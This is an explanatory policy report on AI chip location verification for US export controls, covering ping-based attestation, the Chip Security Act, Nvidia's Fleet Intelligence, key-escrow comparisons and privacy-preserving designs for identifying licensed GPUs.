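Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A reply within 20 milliseconds rules out almost all of China, but not the southern tip of the island of Hainan, which is just under 2,000 km away.

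The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself need time to handle the message. Each millisecond of this delay adds 100 km to the limit. Using landmarks in several cities helps, as it did in Alpay and Alpay's test, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than the signal's speed allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a poor connection can make an honest operator look the same as a smuggler.

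A smuggler could also try to beat the formula with a faster link. Radio signals and lasers between satellites travel at nearly 300,000 km/s, so a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen could in theory take about 17 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use that speed in the formula. A reply after 20 milliseconds would then mean that the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in Shenzhen.

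GPS is much more precise than measuring delays, but less suitable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of data centres and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reaches a similar view. It considers delays hard to fake and precise enough for enforcing export controls.

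### Why the chip has to sign its reply

A fast reply shows only that something near the landmark answered. Suppose an operator in Singapore buys 1,000 GPUs, secretly ships them to Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer behind. If the landmark accepts any reply, the computer can answer within a millisecond on behalf of all 1,000 GPUs.

Requiring a signature prevents this. The landmark sends a fresh nonce, and the reply must contain the GPU's signature on it. The computer in Singapore cannot produce that signature because the private key is inside the GPU, so it has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature to come back, which adds at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

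The key also has to belong to a known chip. If every GPU signed with the same key, or with complete anonymity, the operator could leave one GPU in Singapore to sign replies for the other 999. With a separate key for each GPU, the landmark can keep a list of the 1,000 certificates it expects and check that each one replies quickly.

Signing takes time, which makes the check less precise. If a GPU needed 30 milliseconds to sign, the limit would grow by 3,000 km, and the landmark could not distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but then a smuggler who made the GPU sign faster could keep it farther away and still pass the check. The landmark could instead time a much simpler response and have the chip sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

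The check fails if the smuggler extracts the key and puts it in the computer in Singapore. A smuggler has the hardware and plenty of time, and TEE.fail has already produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Tee and Happel's timing fingerprints could help because they do not depend on the key.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and have revised it several times. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a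 "destination of concern". The requirement would apply as far as practicable, using techniques feasible at the time.

The bill does not prescribe one technique. A draft from July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the options:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular certifications by a company with its headquarters in the US that it can account for all its chips, if it keeps them under secure and continuous control
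- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted landmark server uses secure software or firmware to check where the chip is
- other mechanisms, at the Commerce Secretary's discretion

Rehman says the March 2026 version also offers about four options, from which the Commerce Department chooses. Only ping-based verification has to use a key inside the chip. A data centre with no internet connection could rely on audits, in which an inspector reads the serial numbers off the hardware.

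The bill's wording has also changed. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export, and required export licence holders to notify the government. The March 2026 version is about diversion instead of location. This could matter for privacy, because the Commerce Department could detect diversion by confirming that a chip is still in a permitted country, without recording which building it is in.

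In June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) of Michigan proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill. Under this version, the Commerce Department would first assess possible mechanisms, in consultation with other departments and the public. As part of this assessment, the department would look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip, and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them.

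Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two criticisms of the March version. The first is that it calls for "periodic" inspections, although inspections need to be random or at very short notice. A smuggler with advance warning could borrow GPUs from another company to replace the missing ones. An inspector could detect this by comparing the GPUs' serial numbers with the sales records, but not by just counting them.

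The second criticism is that a year is too long. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Smugglers could divert many chips in that time if the estimates for 2024 are even roughly right.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reports that by July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, and Senate negotiators planned to add all three to their defence bill. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters'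 *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the sponsors needed. On 4 December, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* that, according to people familiar with the talks, negotiators had made only minor changes to the bills and expected to release the full package that week.

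The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century. Al-Eqtisadiah says the act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, which suggests that companies will have alternatives to ping-based checks.

Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Neither would require anyone to identify chips, but stricter limits on legal sales could make smuggling more profitable, and so make the Chip Security Act's checks more important.

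### The new rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting them in another country. In November 2026, BIS issued rules intended to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions this way. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Al-Eqtisadiah calls the measure a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from groups of chips large enough to train advanced models.

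Location verification cannot enforce restrictions on remote use. A GPU in Malaysia will respond to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds whether its tenant is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To find out who is using the GPU, BIS needs the cloud company's customer records. A device certificate could help BIS match a customer to a particular machine, but it contains no information about the customer.

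Nvidia said on 30 November that it would apply the new rules worldwide, and it supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips.

The rules already affect sellers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He supports more safeguards but worries that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

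### How Nvidia moved from an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. According to Martin, Nvidia was still promoting the tool in May 2026 as a way for customers to monitor their own GPUs.

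On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to check at customers' sites that its products remain where they are permitted to be.

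The announcement describes customers verifying their own chips for an audit, not BIS monitoring the chips directly. Suppose a neocloud has bought 2,000 GPUs but its records show only 1,700. BIS could ask what happened to the other 300, and Nvidia could look up when it sold them. The method can work even though a smuggler would never install the software, because the missing GPUs don't have to report anything.

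The requirement applies only to neoclouds, which leaves a large gap. The Indian pharmaceutical company in the reported Russian case was not a cloud provider, so it would not have had to use the tool. Nvidia can try to detect such buyers before a sale or visit them afterwards, but it would not have their Fleet Intelligence records.

If the upper end of CNAS's range is right, smugglers may have diverted more GPUs in 2024 alone than the 100,000 that Fleet Intelligence monitored in November 2026.

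Some companies may accept monitoring because it helps them buy chips. Rudometkin said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

### What CSET recommends

In a CSET report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare ways to verify a chip's location on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They conclude that ping-based verification and physical inspections are the most feasible, and recommend using inspections to follow up on leads from the pings.

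The table summarises the main alternatives. The points about inspections and video come from IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and those about GPS from Transformer.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | A landmark times the chip's signed reply | It needs a network connection and gives only a rough location |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and examines the chips | It takes a lot of work and money |
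| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The owner can stage the video or generate it with AI |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | The chips are out of use, and having them does not prove where they normally run |
| Inventory software | The owner's system lists its chips and their locations | The owner may be able to enter false information |
| GPS | The chip calculates its position from satellite signals | The signals are weak indoors and easy to fake |

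CSET found that ping-based verification is cheaper than physical inspections and better able to handle a growing number of chips. It describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial", whereas Transformer cites research suggesting that Nvidia could roll out the necessary firmware update for less than a million dollars.

These judgements may be compatible, because a firmware update is only one part of the system. Somebody also has to run the landmarks, keep a record of where each chip should be, and investigate chips that fail. Checking a million GPUs every hour would take fewer than 300 checks a second, which a few servers could probably handle. But if 1% of those GPUs are switched off or under repair in a given week, 10,000 will not reply, and inspectors cannot visit them all.

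CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. One shortcoming is that a slow reply proves little, so the system can confirm that honest operators' chips are in the right place much more easily than it can show where a smuggled chip is. IAPS argues that a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as doing so raises their costs.

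If policymakers go ahead, CSET advises BIS to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that the industry can develop and test different solutions. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

CSET recommends more centralised reporting, in which a single entity knows the intended location of each chip and reports any chip that is elsewhere, even after several resales. The entity could be BIS, the companies that design the chips, or trusted third parties. Without this, a reseller could pass a chip on and leave nobody responsible for checking it.

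CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, for example, it could lose a customer by reporting missing chips. A third party would also keep the location data from Nvidia, which negotiates prices with the chips' operators. But the third party would still hold a record of where every covered chip is supposed to be, and that record would include far more companies than any one operator's records do.

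### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this."

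Foster's account is second-hand evidence. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says Nvidia agrees that it can implement software-based location verification.

Nvidia's decision in November is stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to require a tool it thinks won't work. But Fleet Intelligence differs from the ping-based system that CSET prefers. It collects data through a program on the operator's machine, and Nvidia runs the service, whereas CSET wants an independent party to run the landmarks. Its use on 100,000 GPUs shows that Nvidia can monitor a large fleet when customers cooperate, but not that the system can withstand an operator who tries to deceive it.

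Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Chips sit inside servers, often in data centres where several companies share control, and regulators would need vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation from other countries. Shared control is less of an obstacle to a ping, because the GPU signs with its own key whichever server it is in. Foreign cooperation matters more for inspections, since a US inspector may need permission to enter a foreign data centre.

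The article also argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is sound. Better timing would not answer it, but the remote-access rules try to address it.

The bill's wording meets some of the industry's concerns. The March 2026 version limits the requirement to what is practicable and feasible, and allows on-site audits, which are an established and tested practice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, which addresses separate objections about backdoors.

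### Which tasks require a chip's identity

Some of the government's aims require knowing exactly which chip is responding, while others require only telling chips apart. The table separates the two kinds of aim.

| Task | Does the checker need to know which chip it is? |
|---|---|
| Tracing a smuggled chip to its original buyer | Yes, to find the chip in the sales records |
| Following a chip through several resales | Yes, or at least a label that stays the same for every owner |
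| Counting the chips at one site | No, but the checker must be able to notice if one chip answers twice |
| Proving that a chip is in a permitted region | No, if the checker knows that the chip is genuine and covered by the licence |
| Finding out who is using a chip remotely | No, the checker needs to know the customer |

Suppose BIS has licensed an operator in Malaysia to have 1,000 GPUs, and a landmark in Singapore receives fast, signed replies from 960 different GPUs. BIS then knows that 40 are missing or offline and can send an inspector, without having identified any individual GPU. It needs only a guarantee that no GPU answered twice and that every GPU that answered belongs to the licensed group.

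If police seize 40 GPUs in another country, they can trace them without attestation by reading the serial numbers off the hardware and asking Nvidia who bought them. Remote identification is useful when investigators don't have the chip, for example if a GPU sold to a Malaysian operator contacts Nvidia's verification service from a Chinese network. The device certificate could then lead investigators to the sale.

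Counting becomes harder when GPUs can move between sites. Two operators, each licensed for 1,000 GPUs, could share 1,000 between them and divert the other 1,000. If inspectors visited one site on Monday and the other on Friday, the operators could move the shared GPUs in between, and the inspectors would count 1,000 at each site. To catch this, inspectors need a label for each GPU that stays the same at both sites, though it does not have to be the serial number.

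Another approach is to check whether chips have stayed together. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly contact their neighbours to confirm that they are still there. The method doesn't reveal exactly where the systems are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection, but could do so by diverting an entire data centre's GPUs.

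## Do the objections to key escrow apply to chip identification?

Most objections to key escrow also apply to chip identification, but usually with less at stake. Key escrow means giving a third party copies of decryption keys, and the US government proposed it in the 1990s so that police could listen to encrypted calls. An attestation key can only sign, so identifying a chip does not expose its owner's data. Identification also adds little complexity, because the chips already have identity keys. But thieves could steal the records of which chip was where, and the companies holding those records could misuse them. The keys that Nvidia installed for confidential computing already have a second use in export enforcement. Foreign customers may also distrust a chip even if it cannot track them.

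### How the Clipper chip worked

On 16 April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authorisation listen to them. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the design. Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Each chip had its own identifier, its own 80-bit device key, and an 80-bit family key that was the same in every chip.

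The facility that programmed the chips split a copy of each device key into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one and the Treasury held the other. The parts combine through an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the parts 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, because any key is still possible depending on the other part.

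At the start of a call, each phone sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the call's own key, encrypted with the device key (80 bits), the chip's identifier (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted all of this with the family key. Police with a wiretap could then decrypt the call in four steps:

1. They decrypted the field with the family key and read the chip's identifier.
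2. They sent the identifier to both agencies, along with certification of their legal authority.
3. The agencies supplied their parts, and a special processor combined them into the device key.
4. The processor used the device key to recover the call's key, and then decrypted the call.

The police could identify a Clipper chip without either escrow agency. Anyone with the family key could therefore tell which chip was making a call, and link its calls to each other, without being able to listen. Clipper let the government identify chips and read messages, while attestation only lets a vendor identify chips.

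Companies did not have to use Clipper, as NIST stressed in 1994, but the government made encryption products easier to export if they included escrow. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, a phone attachment that cost over $1,000. Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, thinks escrow would have failed even with a better design, because the growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers and customers had little reason to buy special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. The government gave up on escrow by the end of the 1990s.

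### Why both sides cite Clipper

Nvidia used Clipper as a warning in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argues that a built-in backdoor or kill switch creates a single point of failure, whereas sound security has several layers. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do great harm. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He does not object to "optional software features, controlled by the user".

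Most of Reber's argument does not apply to chip identification, because identifying a chip does not switch it off. The nearest equivalent to switching it off is Nvidia's ability to revoke a GPU's certificate, which withdraws Nvidia's assurance about the GPU but leaves it running. Reber's defence of optional software also fits poorly with Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US.

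The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with Clipper for three reasons:

- Location checks can run on existing GPUs after a software update, whereas Clipper required new hardware.
- The checks cannot read what a GPU is computing, whereas the government designed Clipper so that it could read messages.
- Companies would run the checks openly and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme.

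The point about content matters most, because the purpose of escrow was to read messages. The point about hardware is true only because Nvidia's GPUs already have identity keys. Leaving companies in charge avoids giving the government a live feed, but an operator may not want Nvidia to have the data either, and a court could order any of the companies to hand it over. Clipper was also milder in one respect, because businesses could ignore it, while exporters of covered chips would have to comply with the Chip Security Act.

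The Action Fund adds that Nvidia already collects data, such as power readings, that reveals more than a location check would. But an operator can often avoid that monitoring now, and a legal requirement would take away some of that choice.

### What a thief could steal

Escrow would have put many valuable secrets in one place. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, warned that a thief who stole a few of an escrow agent's keys might unlock most of a company's data. They contrasted this with a certification authority, the role a chip vendor plays in attestation. A certification authority normally handles only public keys, so a thief who stole its own key could forge certificates but not read anyone's messages.

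Forged certificates could still lead to stolen data in confidential computing. A thief with Nvidia's certification key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine GPU, and a key broker might then send that computer the key that decrypts a model's weights. The thief would also have to fake the CPU's evidence and get the customer to use the machine. Even then, the certification key would not decrypt anything recorded in the past, whereas Clipper's keys would have decrypted calls recorded years earlier.

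| What a thief might steal | Who holds it | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's device keys, with the family key | Two US agencies, with the police holding the family key | Decrypt past and future calls |
| A vendor's certification key | Nvidia, Intel or AMD | Make fake chips look genuine |
| Copies of the chips' own secrets | Intel and AMD | Sign false evidence in the name of real chips |
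| Verification records | Vendors and other verifiers | Learn which chips were where, and when |

Intel and AMD come closest to key escrow, because they keep copies of their CPUs' secrets or values derived from them. In 1998, Abelson and colleagues saw no justification for giving third parties access to signature keys, because a thief could use them to impersonate the owners. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how thieves stole the seed keys for login tokens made by the security company RSA in 2011. It is unclear whether Nvidia keeps copies of the secrets it burns into its GPUs.

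Verification records are the other obvious target. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, argued in Tech Policy Press that tracking could expose sensitive locations more than it protects them. A list of every covered chip would show how much computing power a foreign military or intelligence agency has and roughly where, though the sites of many large data centres are already public.

Records that link chips to buyers are easier to protect than escrowed keys. The US government wanted police to be able to decrypt a call within two hours. Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that demands for such rapid access make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders. An investigator tracing a smuggled GPU can usually wait a few days, so Nvidia could keep the table that matches certificates to buyers offline. Verifiers could also delete old records. These measures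 would reduce the risk of a breach, but the objection that stored data creates a concentrated target would still apply.

### How much complexity identification adds

Every new feature can interact with others to create vulnerabilities. When the US National Security Agency examined phone switches built for legally required wiretapping, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted, according to the 2015 report by Abelson and colleagues.

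In 1994, Blaze found a flaw in Clipper itself. The receiving chip relied on the 16-bit checksum to decide whether an access field was valid, so a user could submit random fields until the chip accepted one, which took about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts. The chips would then encrypt normally, but the police could not recover the key. Denning and Smid put the time for this search at about 42 minutes, which was too slow for a phone call but might have worked for email.

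Identifying a GPU requires less new technology than key escrow, because Nvidia's GPUs already sign reports with their own keys. Ping-based location checks add a timed exchange and some servers. Outsiders can also test attestation more easily than a wiretapping system. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that police access is hard to test because it is used in secret. By contrast, researchers could run an H100 themselves and have analyzed its attestation process.

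Hoefer argues that "call home" features in chips would be a cybersecurity vulnerability, open to manipulation and targeted attacks. This worry applies more to monitoring software than to signatures. The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on every monitored machine and sends data out, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way in. A data centre that accepted inspections instead would avoid that risk.

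The complexity objection is therefore weak against identification. It is stronger against direct anonymous attestation, which would add new cryptography to the GPU's firmware.

### Misuse by insiders and governments

The 2015 report by Abelson and colleagues describes two cases in which people misused lawful wiretapping systems. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have taken money to help somebody wiretap 6,000 people, including judges and journalists. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful access built into a Vodafone Greece switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

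An insider at a chip vendor could sell a competitor a list of an operator's GPUs or revoke a certificate to cause trouble, but could not use attestation to listen to anyone. Clipper's designers divided the work to guard against insiders. Escrow officers could not decrypt calls, the police could not get a device key without both escrow agencies, and the system kept audit records throughout. Nvidia can search its own records or revoke a GPU's certificate without a second institution's agreement.

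A government could misuse the same powers. In 1998, Abelson and colleagues warned that police agencies might use escrowed keys to help their own country's companies. The US government could similarly use Nvidia's records to find out how many GPUs a foreign cloud company has, which might help an American rival. A later government could also press Nvidia to revoke the certificates of chips in a country it was in a dispute with. The chips' operators would then lose any customers who require attestation.

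The objection about misuse applies to chip identification, although the victims would lose commercial secrets or customers rather than the privacy of their conversations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act does not permit government surveillance, but that does not limit what the government could obtain under other laws.

### How an identifier gains new uses

An identifier can provoke strong opposition even if it doesn't give anyone access to data. On 20 January 1999, Intel announced that each of its new Pentium III PC processors would have a unique serial number. Any program written to request it could read the 96-bit number, as the InformationWeek columnist Langa explained. Intel said websites could use it to verify their customers' identities. Users could turn the number off, but it came back on each time the computer restarted, according to a news report posted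 to the Cypherpunks mailing list.

Privacy groups called for a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". The Electronic Privacy Information Center expected many websites to collect the serial numbers and store them in databases. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the serial number to a Social Security number, which many US organisations use to identify people.

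Intel quickly offered a software patch that kept the number switched off unless the user turned it on. According to Tech Monitor, the boycott's organisers met Intel's executives on 28 January and decided that the patch did not resolve their concerns. WSWS's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999) reports that on 26 February Intel launched the chip with the number included, and that privacy advocates complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

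In April 2000, an unnamed Intel source said the company would leave the number out of its next chip because the benefits were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us", according to a news report posted to the Politech mailing list (2000). Intel also left out support for hardware digital certificates.

The fear of pooled databases applies equally to the ueid in Nvidia's tokens, which is the same for every relying party. The identification is also stronger, because a GPU proves its identity with a private key. The Pentium III did not sign its serial number, so a dishonest program could have sent a false one. But Intel's critics worried mainly about people with home computers. Data-centre customers have been more willing to accept identifiers, and many chose Intel's DCAP even though its certificates identify each server.

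Nvidia's identity keys have already gained a second use. Nvidia promotes attestation as a way to protect customers' workloads, and supporters of location checks now want to use it to enforce export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this reuse as an advantage because the infrastructure already exists. The purpose of Fleet Intelligence has widened similarly.

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that some technology policy experts worry location tracking could eventually lead to more intrusive controls on chips. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, but a later law could. Expansion of purpose is the objection to key escrow most clearly supported by what has already happened to GPUs.

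### Why foreign customers may distrust the chips

In 2015, Abelson and colleagues asked whether French and German organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data when they could use local ones instead. China raised a similar concern about Nvidia's H20, a GPU that the US had restricted and then agreed to let Nvidia sell there.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator said it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, and within a week Reber repeated the denial in his post.

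The quoted accusation relies on statements by American experts, not on an inspection of the chips. But Nvidia could not easily disprove it, because the GPU's firmware is closed. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, so a foreign customer could also reasonably wonder whether Nvidia had added location tracking in advance. Such distrust can harm a vendor even if the feature does not exist.

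It is hard to tell how much the inquiry affected H20 sales. The US had only just agreed to approve exports again, so sales depended on American export decisions as well as on whether Chinese customers trusted the chip.

Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can help locate their GPUs. This may make Nvidia's assurances less convincing abroad. It does not prove that the regulator was right, because the accusation was about features of the chips themselves, and the Fleet Intelligence agent is software that customers knowingly install.

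Chinese criticism of US chip policy was growing before Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement on 30 November 2026. On 17 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the US enforced its new rules on remote access. On 23 November, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times cited experts who thought American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips, in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Neither the threat nor the article was a response to the requirement, but the requirement could affect Chinese companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds abroad.

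The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that verification could help American chips compete. Without it, the US might restrict sales to any country where smuggling is likely, which would encourage those countries to look for alternatives. This argument may persuade an operator in Malaysia that could not otherwise get a licence. It gives China no reason to trust the chips, since the checks are meant to keep them out of China. In other countries, trust may depend largely on who keeps the records. The Malaysian operator might accept checks by an independent party more readily than checks by its supplier or the US government.

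## Can a regulator identify a chip that stays anonymous to others?

A regulator could identify a chip that stays anonymous to others, although nobody appears to have built such a system for licensed GPUs. Each chip could attach its encrypted identity to every reply, and several institutions would have to cooperate to decrypt it. A simpler option keeps today's device certificates but gives only the regulator the records of who bought which chip. Most routine checks don't require the chip's identity. Anonymity causes the most trouble when a chip stops replying, because the regulator can then identify it only by comparing the chips that still reply with a list.

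### What the regulator needs to know

The table splits the regulator's task into five questions and gives the least identifying design for each.

| Question | Least identifying design | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Is this chip genuine? | An anonymous signature from a group of all the vendor's chips | One of the vendor's chips answered |
| Is it one of the licensed chips? | A zero-knowledge proof that the chip is on the licensed list | One of the listed chips answered |
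| Is it in a permitted region? | A timed reply with an anonymous signature | A genuine or licensed chip is near a landmark |
| How many distinct chips are here? | A pseudonym that lasts for one audit period | The number of chips, and which replies in that period came from the same chip |
| Which chip is this? | An encrypted identity that several parties can decrypt together | The identity of each chip they agree to trace |

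The location check is the least obvious of these, but a proposal for sharing radio frequencies shows how it could work. US rules require devices that share certain frequencies to report where they are. *SLAP* (Darzi and Yavuz, 2025) proposes that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates those frequencies, give each device an anonymous credential. A nearby Wi-Fi access point would then confirm that the device is close and sign a proof of its location. All the access points in a region sign as one group, so the signature doesn't have to reveal which one the device was near.

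Where there is no access point, another device can do the check with a distance-bounding protocol, which avoids the delay of signing each reply:

1. The two devices agree on a secret session key.
2. The verifier sends a random string, and both devices combine it with the key to get the same list of secret bit pairs.
3. The verifier sends a random 0 or 1. The other device immediately returns the first or second bit of the next pair, and the verifier times the reply.
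4. They repeat this many times, and the verifier checks every answer and every delay.

A smuggler could put a computer near the verifier and have it query the distant chip in advance with guessed challenges. The computer would guess half the challenges correctly and could guess the answers to the rest, so it would pass three rounds in four. Its chance of passing all 64 rounds would be 0.75⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

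A hypothetical case shows how four designs would work for GPUs. BIS, the US export-control agency, has licensed an operator in Malaysia to run 1,000 GPUs at one site, and landmark servers check every GPU once an hour. On 15 January, 40 GPUs stop responding, 10 start responding from another country, and the other 950 continue as before. The four designs combine published techniques, but applying them to licensed GPUs here is an illustration, not a proposal by BIS or Nvidia.

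### Pseudonyms for counting chips

In this design, each GPU signs with DAA and sends a pseudonym scoped to "BIS audit, January". BIS counts 1,000 pseudonyms at the Malaysian site until 15 January, then 950 there and 10 abroad. Each pseudonym lasts all month, so BIS can tell that the 10 GPUs abroad used to answer from Malaysia. It can also see which 40 pseudonyms have stopped appearing, but it can't match any pseudonym to a serial number.

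Every GPU gets a new pseudonym on 1 February, so if the GPUs had disappeared overnight on 31 January, BIS would have seen the same totals but could not have told whether the 10 GPUs abroad came from Malaysia.

A shorter audit period gives more anonymity but makes cheating easier. With daily pseudonyms, BIS would count the same GPUs twice if two operators moved them between sites overnight. The period has to be longer than the move takes, and every site has to use the same scope.

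Pseudonyms alone cannot stop an operator from replacing missing GPUs with other genuine ones. If the Malaysian operator bought 50 GPUs on the grey market, BIS would notice 50 new pseudonyms in January. In February all the pseudonyms would be new, and the count at the site would be back to 1,000.

The owner has to trust the firmware to refuse a scope that lasts too long, but does not have to trust Nvidia and the verifier not to collude, because even the DAA issuer cannot recognise a chip's signatures. If the evidence itself is unique to one chip, Birkholz and colleagues suggest property-based attestation, in which a device proves that its configuration has a required property, such as being approved, without revealing the configuration.

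### Proving that a chip is on the licensed list

BIS can exclude unlicensed GPUs by making each GPU prove that it is on a list. When BIS grants the licence, each GPU generates a secret number and sends BIS a hash of it, signed once with its ordinary attestation key. BIS now has 1,000 hashes from genuine GPUs.

BIS combines the 1,000 hashes into a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs to get 500 new hashes, pairs those to get 250, and continues for ten rounds until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry would change the root. To show that it is on the list, a GPU proves in zero knowledge that it knows a secret whose hash, combined with ten neighbouring hashes, gives the root. Revealing its hash and the neighbouring hashes would also prove membership, but would identify the GPU. The zero-knowledge proof can also show that the GPU calculated its monthly pseudonym from that secret, so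 it cannot be counted twice.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports researcher Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for verifying AI training at scale. Proving that a GPU is on a list takes far less computation, and a list of a million GPUs would need only 20 rounds.

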